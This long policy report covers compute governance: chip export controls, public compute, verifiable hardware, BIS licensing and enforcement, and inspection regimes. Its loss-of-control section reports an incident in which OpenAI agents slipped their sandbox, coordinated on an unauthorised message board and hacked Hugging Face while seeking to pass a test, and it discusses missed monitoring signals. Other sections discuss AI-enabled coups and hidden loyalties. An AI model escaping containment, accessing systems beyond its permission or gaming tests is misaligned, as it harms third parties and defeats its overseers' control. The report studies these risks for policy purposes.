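Electricity is a harder constraint for some countries. OpenAI's computing capacity drew about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. All of India's data centres had about 1.5 gigawatts that year, according to ABP Live, and the Indian government accepts that power, water and finance could slow their expansion. Brookings (2026), a US think tank, recommends that countries practise "managed interdependence" instead of trying to secure every input themselves. This means finding out where they depend on others and spreading that dependence over several suppliers and allies.

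A finished model also needs chips to run on. OpenAI used about half of its compute for inference in 2025 and served around a billion users, or roughly 1,150 users per H100-equivalent. At that ratio, a public service for all 69 million people in the UK would need 60,000 H100s, eleven times as many as Isambard-AI has. It would need them permanently, whereas a training run needs them for only a few months. Inference also depends heavily on memory and the links between chips, so the chips' raw speed only partly indicates how much inference they can do. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing power grew only 2.6-fold.

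### OpenAI, DeepSeek and the Swiss universities

OpenAI has staff, customers and more chips than any other developer on Epoch AI's list, but it still appears to be short of compute. It has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. New users add to the shortage by taking capacity that its researchers could have used. The main limit on OpenAI is therefore how quickly it can pay for data centres and find partners to build them.

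DeepSeek's compute shortage is more severe, and the company blamed limited training compute for gaps in its V3.2 model's knowledge. Chinese suppliers cannot make up the shortage soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and estimates that a large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Money would remain a problem even if the US lifted its export controls, because China's six leading AI companies earn only about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI.

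Apertus, the Swiss universities' model, took about twice as much training compute as DeepSeek-V3 but was further behind the leading models of its time, so a shortage of chips for the final run cannot explain the gap. DeepSeek had a more efficient design, and the Swiss team had aims besides performance, such as serving less common languages. A larger award of computing time would have helped the Swiss team, but to compete with DeepSeek they would also have needed more experiments, more specialised staff and probably a narrower goal.

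## Which risks grow and which shrink

Wider access can mean that more people use a model through its developer's website, run a downloaded copy or train a model of their own. A developer can watch for abuse on its own website and ban a customer, but it can't do either with a downloaded copy. So the effect on risk depends on the form of access as well as how many people have it.

### Misuse

The case for restricting access is clearest where an attacker needs to succeed only once. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) want governments to treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium, tracking them and denying them to terrorists and small hostile states. They cite Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with limited expertise whose 1995 nerve-gas attack on the Tokyo subway killed 13 people and injured more than 5,000. A similar group could do far more harm if an AI system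 supplied the missing expertise.

Their argument depends on whether AI helps attackers more than defenders. They would let a technology spread freely if it mainly helped defenders. In biology, they expect AI to help attackers more, because a pathogen multiplies while researchers are still looking for a treatment. Power grids and water systems are also hard to defend, because operators often cannot shut them down to fix a software flaw, and some of the software comes from companies that no longer exist. Programs that are updated frequently, such as the Chrome browser, are more resilient.

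Vitalik Buterin shares the concern about attackers but would rather strengthen defenders than restrict access. He thinks an authority strong enough to block every dangerous use of AI would itself be dangerous. In *My techno-optimism* (2023) he proposed "d/acc" (defensive, or decentralised, acceleration), which means speeding up technologies that favour defence, such as vaccines, air filtration and software with mathematically proven security, and spreading them widely. Wide access to capable models could help defenders, for example by letting volunteers who maintain free software search it for flaws before attackers do.

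*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) argues that controls on a model's capabilities become less practical as training gets cheaper and more developers can build equally capable models. It therefore recommends that society also prepare to avoid harmful uses, defend against them, and repair the damage when defences fail. For a cyberattack on a hospital, this could mean penalties that deter attackers, quicker repair of software flaws, and backups that keep the wards running.

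Hendrycks and colleagues concede that restricting access is a temporary solution that mainly gives governments time to strengthen infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much time restrictions can provide and whether defenders would use it.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyberattack capability. The lag had been six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

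The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as leading American models released four months earlier. The higher figure comes from simulated computer networks. On one of them, a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks. The networks also had no active defenders, so a well-guarded company would be harder to attack.

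A lag of a few months can still be a large difference in ability when the leading models are improving quickly. In April 2026, two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps AISI had ever seen, and AISI's July result cannot be used to predict when open-weight models will match them. Kimi K3 did far worse than the leading American models in the later joint US and British test, but it still beat GLM-5.2. Kimi K3's safeguards did not block offensive work, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

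Chip controls can do little about a model that anyone can download. Hendrycks and colleagues argue for the controls by citing a correlation of over 95 per cent between training compute and benchmark scores. This is good reason to think terrorists could not train a leading model themselves, but they could run somebody else's. At advertised prices, one long attempt at AISI's simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker model. A budget of $10,000 would pay for more than 200 attempts with GLM-5.2.

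The decision to publish a dangerous model therefore affects the risk of misuse more than rules on who may buy chips. Hendrycks and colleagues consider publication a potentially far greater threat than theft by a rival superpower, and want an international ban on releasing models that match expert virologists. That ban is easier to defend than a general limit on access because it targets a field where defence is slow. In software, a few months may be enough to update a browser but not the controls of a power station. AISI's figures cover only cyberattacks, so they are no guide to how long defenders would have in biology.

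### Concentration of power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) explains how advanced AI could help a small group seize power. Past coups needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who could refuse. AI systems that could replace them would remove this check. The danger is greatest if the systems obey one leader, if somebody has secretly trained them to do so, or if only one group has access to the most powerful ones. Davidson and colleagues recommend audits for hidden loyalties, rules that forbid AI systems to assist a coup, and sharing powerful capabilities among several independent institutions.

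Wider access does most to reduce the risk from exclusive access to AI. If courts, legislatures and rival companies have comparable AI, they have a better chance of noticing and resisting a plot. But they also need enough chips to run it. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a country's power to depend on how many AI agents it can run as well as how capable they are. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 320 times as much computing power as the British state has in Isambard-AI. Even if OpenAI published its best model, the company could run hundreds of copies for every one that Isambard-AI could run.

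Wider access could also concentrate power indirectly. If small groups could cause mass casualties with ordinary hardware, voters might accept constant monitoring of computers, and a government could later use that monitoring against its opponents. This is a serious argument for limiting the most dangerous models early, while the rules can still be narrow. No such attack has happened, so there is no direct evidence for the argument.

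State allocation gives governments a limited version of the power that Davidson and colleagues warn about. The US can refuse new chips to a company in Abu Dhabi, but an export licence doesn't let it switch off chips already there or disarm political rivals at home. A national programme with first claim on every new chip would come closer to giving the state exclusive access.

Licences built into chips would give a government that controlled the signing key the power to stop its rivals' data centres and leave its own running. Petrie and colleagues reply that the controls would be in data-centre chips, not personal devices, and that a determined government could get similar power without such controls. It could allow only licensed cloud companies to buy powerful chips, and order those companies to monitor and control their customers.

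This reply leaves out the staff at a cloud company, who can refuse an illegal order, delay it or tell a journalist, whereas a chip stops as soon as its licence runs out. The hardware would remove the same human check whose loss makes AI-enabled coups possible. Requiring several independent parties to sign restores part of that check. Petrie and colleagues also suggest legal or even constitutional limits on the rules, but the strength of those limits would depend on the courts that enforce them.

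Some functions of the same hardware could spread power. Petrie and colleagues describe chips that keep a finished model from leaving its cluster until the developer has shared it with other parties to a treaty. This would prevent exclusive access, but each additional copy could be stolen. Hardware that only verifies claims could also help against secret loyalties by proving that a ministry is running the model that auditors examined, though the auditors might have missed a hidden loyalty.

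### Loss of control

A regulator can station inspectors at five companies much more easily than at 500. More developers also mean more opportunities for an accident. Suppose each developer of advanced AI has a five per cent chance of losing control of a system in a given year. With five developers, the chance of at least one accident is 23 per cent, and with 50 it is 92 per cent. But ten developers with a 2.5 per cent chance each pose no more overall risk than five with a five per cent chance, so better safety research could offset a moderate increase in the number of developers.

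Wider access helps with that research. AISI notes that some safety research, including work by its own Model Transparency team, requires access to a model's weights. Outside researchers can do this work on open-weight models without a developer's permission.

An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 is the best evidence so far on whether a few large developers can keep their systems under control. OpenAI was testing how well its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, could attack software. The agents were supposed to have no internet access, but they got online and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets.

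OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack mainly to an unreleased research model running with reduced safeguards. The agents were looking for ways to pass the test. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed on a message board they had set up without permission. The attack did not improve their scores.

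A team at OpenAI noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not know what these signs meant. The agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI did not connect it to its own agents until 20 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them.

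Money and staff therefore did not guarantee control. OpenAI already had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but had not used it on these tests. The company says the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This may overstate how well the software would have worked, because OpenAI had improved its monitoring using what it learned from the incident.

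The incident also shows how hard outside oversight is, even with a single company to watch. OpenAI asked two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the attack, and the groups published 91 pages. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the company asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. That period excluded the missed warning in May and the agents' later break-in at OpenAI itself. An inspector with a legal right to the records could have chosen which period to examine.

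Having many small developers would not necessarily be safer. Once OpenAI understood the problem, it could isolate the model's weights and delay other training, but nobody can recall an open-weight model. OpenAI also found that its usual instructions and software for ChatGPT could cut the model's tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold on the same kind of test. Someone who downloads a comparable model can leave out such protections, and OpenAI expects open models to reach this level soon.

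Hendrycks and colleagues also worry about AI systems taking over AI research. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person. Even a tenfold overall speed-up would fit a decade of progress into a year, too fast for people to check each step. This danger comes mainly from developers with enormous amounts of compute, so small public awards would add little to it. Supervising the largest clusters would reduce it more than limiting university access would.

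### Racing

Competition can make leaders accept risks they would otherwise reject. Before the first nuclear test, the physicist Arthur Compton set three in a million as the acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that if leaders in an AI race thought the alternative was defeat, they might accept a chance of losing control above ten per cent, more than 30,000 times Compton's limit.

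Verification could reduce that pressure, and Hendrycks and colleagues consider a moratorium without it "toothless". They rely instead on the threat of sabotage, which they expect to deter any state from trying to dominate the others through AI. Verification would help here too, since rivals would have less reason to attack a state's data centre if the state could prove that it served only consumers.

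Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about agreements and note that effective verification has helped make them possible in the past. Their proposals assume strong political will, which verification cannot create if leaders would rather win than slow down. Scher and Thiergart also suggest that states could design AI systems to refuse to help break an agreement. They think this is probably feasible for current systems after a few years of research, but may be extremely difficult for more capable ones.

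More developers would probably make agreement harder. If each party independently had a 90 per cent chance of keeping its promise, the chance that all of them would keep it would be 81 per cent with two parties, 59 per cent with five and 12 per cent with 20. Scher and Thiergart see an advantage in export controls that concentrate chips in a few countries, because fewer governments then have to take part. But the excluded governments would have little reason to support the agreement, and might build their own chip industries outside it.

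*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) presents a mathematical model of competition in which teams can move faster by neglecting safety. Adding teams can increase the danger, and, more surprisingly, so can teams learning more about one another's capabilities. The case for verification still stands, but this result is a reason to reveal as little as possible. A rival would learn much less from a certificate that a training run stayed below a limit than from the AI model's test scores.

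OpenAI's response to the attack on Hugging Face is some evidence that a leading developer will slow down without an agreement. The company paused part of the training of models it planned to release, and its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold when it published its account in August. It reported significant costs and delays. But rivals could not verify the pause, and one company's reaction to its own accident is weak evidence about what competing states would do.

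### Broad access on verifiable hardware

Combining broad access with verifiable hardware is meant to give many people compute while keeping the largest training runs under supervision. Petrie and colleagues outline how this could work technically. Small groups of chips would be free of other rules, while anyone running a large job would have to provide evidence about it. None of the hardware is ready for this use.

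Suppose a government builds a public cluster of 10,000 H100s with guarantee processors, and opens it to anyone:

1. Anyone can book up to 128 chips for up to 100 days without explaining why. Each group works like a temporary fixed set, with only a slow connection to the rest of the cluster.
2. A larger job has to certify the finished model's total compute with signed receipts.
3. If the total reaches 10²⁵ FLOP, training stops until the model has passed an automatic test for dangerous abilities.
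4. A model above that threshold can leave the cluster only in encrypted form, for use on chips that enforce the same rules.

The group size comes from Scher and Thiergart, whose example of 128 chips has an outside connection just fast enough to carry a model's answers. At 40 per cent utilisation, 128 chips could perform about 4.4 × 10²³ FLOP in 100 days, or about four per cent of the threshold. The rules would treat four typical jobs very differently:

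| Job | Training compute (FLOP) | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Adapting a downloaded 70-billion-parameter model with 100 million tokens | 4.2 × 10¹⁹ | Group size only |
| Training an 8-billion-parameter model on one trillion tokens | 4.8 × 10²² | Group size only |
| Training a model the size of Apertus | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | Certified total |
| Training a model twice as large as the threshold allows without a test | 2 × 10²⁵ | Certified total and a safety test |

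The arrangement works well for the last two jobs. A university could train a model like Apertus in three months on 2,000 chips and prove to a regulator, without handing over its data, that the run stayed below the threshold. A startup could exceed the threshold but would have to pass the test. Petrie and colleagues add that the hardware could keep the test questions secret from the developer, so the developer could not train the model on them. The arrangement would reduce the risk of losing control of a large new model and give rival states a working example of private verification.

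The first job is the most worrying for misuse. Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model a little further, can remove a model's safeguards or improve a harmful skill. Eight H100s could complete this job in less than four hours, using about 240,000 times less compute than the threshold. The downloaded model would also have no receipt, so the hardware would have no record of the compute used to train it. The cluster could reject models without receipts, but that would exclude almost every existing open-weight model and much useful research, and the user could still rent eight chips elsewhere.

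Small models trained from scratch would escape too, and they will become more capable. If the compute needed to train a model falls threefold each year, as in the earlier example, a model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today would take 3.7 × 10²³ in three years, which one free booking would cover. To prevent this, the government would have to keep shrinking the free groups, which would gradually take away the broad access that the cluster was meant to provide.

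A determined user could also make about 23 free bookings under different names and combine them, using decentralised training methods that need little communication. Identity checks would make this harder, but would exclude people who can't prove who they are. Petrie and colleagues warn that when a system consists of several specialised networks that hardly communicate, the hardware might treat each one as a separate small model. They suggest having developers report basic facts about their runs, so that a regulator can look for many similar runs happening at the same time.

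The safety test is also a weak point. Scher and Thiergart caution that the science of testing models is at an early stage, so a genuine test result may still miss an important danger. A test can also be dangerous to run, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during one. A rule that requires tests for dangerous abilities must therefore also require a secure place to run them, and a receipt from the chips cannot show that the surrounding network is secure.

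The combined arrangement therefore works well for supervising large public training runs but protects poorly against misuse. It would also have little effect on racing as long as the largest developers trained on their own unmodified chips. Extending the hardware to those developers would cover the most important runs, but it would again raise the question of who controls the rules.

In the table below, "evidence" means somebody has observed or measured at least part of the effect, and "argument" means the entry relies on reasoning alone.

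| Arrangement | Misuse | Concentration of power | Loss of control | Racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware that only verifies claims | Little change (argument) | Slightly lower if auditors can check models in use (argument) | Lower for declared large runs (argument) | Lower if rivals accept the checks (argument) |
| Limits built into chips | Lower for new models only (argument) | Higher, less so with several signatories (argument) | Lower, because someone can halt a run (argument) | Lower if all chipmakers take part (argument) |
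| Public compute | Little change (argument) | Little change; no new frontier developer yet (evidence) | Slightly lower through outside research (argument) | Little change (argument) |
| Export licensing | Little effect on downloadable models (evidence) | Higher, in favour of the licensing state (argument) | Fewer projects to oversee (argument) | Delays Chinese developers (evidence); may deepen rivalry (argument) |
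| One international project | Lower if it keeps its models secure (argument) | Much higher (argument) | Unclear; ample resources did not prevent OpenAI's incident (evidence) | Lower if every major state complies (argument) |
| Decentralised training | Little change while its models are weak (evidence) | Slightly lower (argument) | Higher if nobody can stop a run (argument) | Higher, because limits are harder to verify (argument) |
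| Publishing model weights | Higher for cyberattacks, because safeguards are removable (evidence) | Lower for those with enough chips (argument) | Helps safety research but prevents recall (evidence) | Higher if leaders hurry to stay ahead (argument) |
| Broad access on verifiable hardware | Slightly higher; misses fine-tuning and small models (argument) | Slightly lower, depending on who sets the rules (argument) | Lower for large runs on the cluster (argument) | Little change unless private developers join (argument) |

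## What each arrangement costs to run and whom it relies on

A rule reduces risk only if people do a good job of reading applications, visiting data centres, following up alarms and hearing complaints. BIS is the best-documented supervisor of AI chips because it has to account to Congress for its staff and money.

### What BIS had to work with in 2026

BIS received $235 million for fiscal year 2026 and asked for $450 million for 2027 (Torres, 2026, *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*). At $30,000 each, the 2026 budget would buy about 7,800 H100s. The enforcement unit has $122 million of that budget and 299 positions. Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July that its staff are "spread too thin" (Kessler, 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*). He asked for 669 positions and for 65 enforcement officials abroad, up from 25. A year earlier, BIS had asked for a similar expansion, with $106 million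 and 226 positions for more enforcement staff at home and abroad (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025, *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission*).

Chips are only part of the enforcement unit's work. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* for 2025 also lists convictions for smuggling guns to Mexico and aircraft parts to Venezuela. That year, BIS completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries on how foreign buyers used American goods. If it also monitored the location of a million chips, and the system wrongly flagged one in a thousand each month, following up the 1,000 monthly false alarms in person would use up a year's worth of checks in less than two months.

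Other duties can also take agents away from investigations. In November, *The Atlantic* reported that the Commerce Department had assigned BIS agents to guard the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. RedState's *New Revelations About Lutnick's Security Detail Put Commerce's Priorities Under Scrutiny* (2026), a summary on a conservative news site, says that three or four of the fewer than 200 agents served at a time. The department cited credible threats against him. Nobody has shown that the guard duty delayed a chip case, but some cases have moved slowly. Commerce says it began investigating Megaspeed, the Singapore importer, in 2024, but it didn't put the company on the Entity List, its trade blacklist, until 23 November 2026.

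Licensing has grown even less than enforcement. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies GAO Says* (2025) reports that the licensing unit had 218 positions in 2024, one more than in 2013. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that BIS had no long-term workforce plan. BIS has since lost 101 employees, 19 per cent of its staff, according to a Bloomberg analysis reported in Tom's Hardware's *US export control agency has lost nearly a fifth*.

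Bloomberg's sources also said Kessler insists on examining nearly every licence application himself. BIS processed about 30,500 applications in 2025, or roughly 122 per working day, which would leave him about four minutes for each if he did nothing else for eight hours a day.

### The licence backlog

Applications took an average of 38 days in 2023, 60 in 2024 and 62 in 2025. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren, its senior Democrat, cites the increase since 2023 as evidence that the current leadership is failing. But most of the increase came before that leadership took over, and a 43-day government shutdown slowed reviews in late 2025.

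The official average also leaves out pending applications, and it covers all goods. Chip companies report longer delays. The average for chip exports to allies was 76 days in the first half of 2025, according to industry data cited in Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. In early 2026, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a US think tank, surveyed 31 exporters, most of them large semiconductor companies. More than half reported average waits of over 180 days, twice the legal limit of 90, according to CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*. The US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026) describes some applications as pending for one to two years.

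Both surveys went to companies that want faster licences, and CSIS warns that dissatisfied companies may have been more likely to reply. Some of the delay may also be deliberate. BIS says it approved only 16 new licences for companies on the Entity List in the last nine months of 2025, whereas the previous administration approved over 2,100. But an applicant who hears nothing for a year cannot tell whether BIS is being cautious or has neglected the application. More than half of the companies in the CSIS survey said they had lost business because of delays.

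Slow licensing that leaves officials a lot of discretion favours companies with connections. Several companies told CSIS that they had hired law firms with personal ties to BIS officials just to learn the status of an application. Kessler reportedly told companies to call him to get a licence approved. Warren also suggests a link between the UAE's better treatment under US export rules and Emirati investments in the Trump family's cryptocurrency ventures. Warren is a political opponent of Trump, and the timing does not prove a bargain, but outsiders can neither confirm nor rule out the link when officials publish few reasons for their decisions.

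Fines create another bad incentive, because an agency that justifies its budget by the fines it collects has a reason to pursue large American companies, which can pay, ahead of a small trader in Hong Kong who moves the chips and then disappears. Lutnick told Congress that new enforcement agents would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). BIS penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025.

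### Administering public compute

Giving away computing time takes much less administration. The UK's 2026 AI Open Access round had eight million GPU hours to award, which the government valued at about £25 million. The smallest award was 50,000 hours, so the round could have at most 160 winners.

If 300 teams apply and each does five reviews at three hours per review, the reviewing would take 4,500 hours, or about two and a half years of work for one person. At £50 an hour, it would cost £225,000, less than one per cent of the value of the computing time. UKRI also needs staff to check eligibility and subsidy rules, and the universities need engineers to run the machines. Most of the cost, though, is the machines and their electricity.

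Applicants have to reveal their research plans to other applicants, some of whom may be rivals. A mistaken rejection can delay a project by months, though the team can apply again or rent chips elsewhere. The main opportunity for abuse is favouritism. Sovereign AI, for example, both awards GPU hours and invests in startups, so it could favour companies in which it has a stake.

This is cheap partly because UKRI asks little about safety. If it had to test every finished model for dangerous abilities, it would need specialists like those at the AI Security Institute, and probably secure machines.

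### Nuclear inspections as a yardstick

Verifiable hardware would need a different kind of supervisor, one staffed by people who can audit firmware, dissect chips and repeat parts of a training run. It would have to compete with Nvidia and OpenAI to hire them. Ansari observes that policy researchers, lawyers and political scientists have written almost all the proposals for such hardware, without examining the engineering in detail.

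The usual model for the supervisor is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In recent years it has spent about €150 million a year of its regular budget on safeguards, which are checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Safeguards cover more than 1,300 facilities and other sites, and the agency makes about 3,000 inspections and other visits a year. The cost is about €50,000 per visit, including laboratories, cameras and analysts.

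If an AI treaty covered 500 large data centres and inspectors visited each one every 100 days, they would make about 1,800 visits a year. At the IAEA's cost per visit, the inspections would total about €90 million a year, far less than the $870 million price of 29,000 H100s. New sensors and trusted clusters would add to the cost, but money is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

Decentralised training would increase the number of owners to inspect. If one per cent of the world's AI compute belonged to people with the equivalent of 16 H100s each, a treaty with a limit at that level would cover more than 10,000 additional owners, about eight times the number of IAEA sites. Inspectors could not visit them all regularly. Today the organisers of each training run check for faulty updates, not for breaches of the law.

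The nuclear comparison also fails because nuclear material is hard to make and leaves physical traces. Inspectors can weigh it, check the result against the operator's records, and find tiny particles on a surface long after the work that produced them. Unless something recorded its work, a chip used for 100 days on a forbidden training run looks the same as one used to simulate the weather.

The dangerous amount also changes much faster for compute than for plutonium. The IAEA has for decades treated eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. If better methods cut the compute needed for a dangerous ability to a third each year, a fixed compute limit would be nine times too high after two years.

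Late detection is also less useful for AI than for plutonium. Someone who diverts plutonium still has to build a weapon, and needs more plutonium for the next one. A developer can copy a finished model within hours, so inspectors who discover the training run a month later may have no way to undo it.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five states as nuclear powers and does not require them to accept the inspections it imposes on its other members. An AI treaty that likewise exempted the most powerful states would not require inspections in the US and China, which have most of the world's AI compute.

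### Evidence and trade secrets

A cloud data centre may hold the private data of thousands of customers, including medical records, unpublished research and the weights of several competing models. Inspectors at a reactor rarely come across such data. Inspectors want to see enough to rule out cheating, but developers want to keep their weights and methods from rivals, including any who employ or bribe an inspector.

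Confidential checks answer this well when both sides agree on a narrow question in advance, such as whether a training run's total stayed below 10²⁵ FLOP. But if the verifier can keep asking new questions, the answers gradually reveal the secret. Suppose the total lies between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ FLOP, and the verifier can choose a new limit each time. By halving the range on a logarithmic scale with every question, it could work out the total to within half a per cent after ten yes-or-no answers:

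10^(2 ÷ 2¹⁰) ≈ 1.0045

A treaty would therefore have to specify which questions inspectors may ask and how often. Developers would also have to trust the hardware that runs the check, which is difficult after the successful attacks on commercial attestation in 2025.

Confidential checks are less useful for cloud customers, because the regulator often wants to know the customer's identity. The BIS rule of November 2026 extends scrutiny beyond the direct customer, as Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. A data centre may therefore have to ask about its customers' customers and share the answers with chip suppliers that may also sell to its competitors.

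An independent clearing house could reduce this problem. Data centres would send it their customer lists, and it would tell suppliers only whether a sale needs a licence. But the clearing house would then hold a list of who rents AI chips and how many, which would be valuable to spies and commercial rivals. Confidential checks therefore protect a developer's weights better than they protect a customer's anonymity.

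### Legal objections

Legal critics object that the Chip Security Act, as introduced in 2025, sets a duty without saying how the government would enforce it. The bill lets the Commerce Secretary check a chip's location and owner however he considers suitable, but names no penalty for noncompliance. Existing export law punishes wilful violations with up to 20 years in prison. But prosecutors have to prove intent, so a company may prefer to do only the minimum checks and avoid learning that its chips have been diverted. Congress could address this by adding a presumption of knowledge to the bill, like the one in the November rule.

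US law against hacking would not fill the gap. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes people who use a computer without permission. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that liability depends on whether someone was entitled to access the computer or the information on it, regardless of their purpose. A customer who lawfully rents chips and trains a forbidden model on them would probably not break this law.

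Critics also want Congress to make delay checks the default and require any company that prefers another method to justify it in writing. They want the law to specify what a chip registry should contain, protect the registry against theft, and fund BIS's new duties. A default would prevent companies from choosing an inventory system that is easy to falsify, but it might tie the law to one technique for years. Congress would do better to set the security standard and let BIS update the method.

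Domestic inspections raise constitutional questions that BIS cannot settle by writing a rule. In 2015, the Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles law that let police inspect hotel guest records on demand, because hotels had no chance to object before a neutral decision-maker. The court makes exceptions for a few closely regulated industries, such as gun dealing, but it has never decided whether AI data centres qualify. It also held in 1984 that trade secrets can be property, so a government that reveals them after promising confidentiality may owe compensation. A law that gave companies a quick hearing and bound inspectors to secrecy would be more likely to survive a legal challenge.

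Foreign companies have less protection. US export law exempts BIS from most of the usual requirements for public consultation and court review, so a data centre in Thailand that loses a licence by mistake can do little except ask BIS to reconsider. European data centres may also face conflicting duties, because the names of a customer's owners and directors are personal data under EU law, and a data centre in Germany needs a legal basis before it can send them to an American supplier.

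### Countries with few chips

The survey of nine large cloud companies found AI chips in only 33 countries. Other countries have little influence over the rules but are still subject to them. Malaysian or Brazilian companies now need US licences for chips that American companies can bring into those countries without one.

The November rule also affects countries that design chips. Factories need a licence to hand over certain advanced chips unless BIS has approved the designer or the designer qualifies as "authorized". Holland & Knight point out that companies headquartered in Israel cannot qualify, so those without approval face immediate disruption. Israel is a close US ally, but its government had no vote on the rule.

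Ansari cites Haydn Belfield's description of the US chip controls as the beginnings of a non-proliferation regime. Under the nuclear regime, states that gave up nuclear weapons kept a right to peaceful nuclear technology in return, and they can vote in the IAEA's General Conference and win seats on its board. The US can change its chip rules without offering other countries either.

Shared control of the keys for verifiable hardware would give countries with little compute a joint veto over new rules if they held three of seven seats and each rule needed five signatures. The veto would need a safe fallback, because if chips stop working without regular updates, a deadlock could shut them down for everyone. The US is also unlikely to accept a veto from states that own few chips unless it gets something valuable in return, such as inspections in China.

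Another proposal is to offer access in return for verification. *Chips for Peace* (2024), by the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe, suggests that the US and its allies regulate advanced AI jointly, share its benefits widely, and keep countries outside the arrangement from undermining it. One per cent of the world's AI compute would give each of 31 countries a machine the size of Isambard-AI. The chips would cost about $5 billion at $30,000 per H100, less than one per cent of what the five largest American cloud companies are expected to spend on AI infrastructure in 2026.

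A country that received such a machine would have something to lose by cheating. But it would depend on the donor for replacement chips, and many countries lack the electricity and engineers to run one. The offer would be more credible if the treaty guaranteed a supply for several years and only an independent panel could suspend it. Recruiting and training inspectors from these countries would also help, because their governments would have their own experts to judge whether an accusation was fair.

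### The burdens compared

The arrangements also differ in what they require of users who have done nothing wrong. Someone who trains a model on verifiable hardware might disclose only a few hashes and a certified total, whereas someone who rents chips abroad may have to name their company's owners. An error in a verification system leads to an unnecessary inspection, but a faulty licence built into a chip can stop a hospital's computers. The numbers below for inspections and decentralised training depend on the assumptions in the examples above.

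| Arrangement | Supervisor | Number supervised | Main cost | Main abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware that only verifies claims | A regulator or treaty inspectors | About 500 large data centres | Specialist staff, sensors and trusted clusters | Spying on developers and their customers |
| Limits built into chips | Whoever holds the signing keys | Every owner of a controlled chip | Protecting keys, and interruptions from faults | Shutting down rivals |
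| Public compute | A funding body, such as UKRI | Up to 160 winners in one British round | Machines and electricity | Favouring connected companies |
| State allocation | BIS | About 30,500 licence applications in 2025, for all goods | Delays and lost sales | Trading licences for political or financial favours |
| Decentralised training | The organisers of each run; a regulator if the law covers small owners | 330 machines in one run; more than 10,000 owners under a strict limit | Finding and checking small owners | Intrusive monitoring of private computers |
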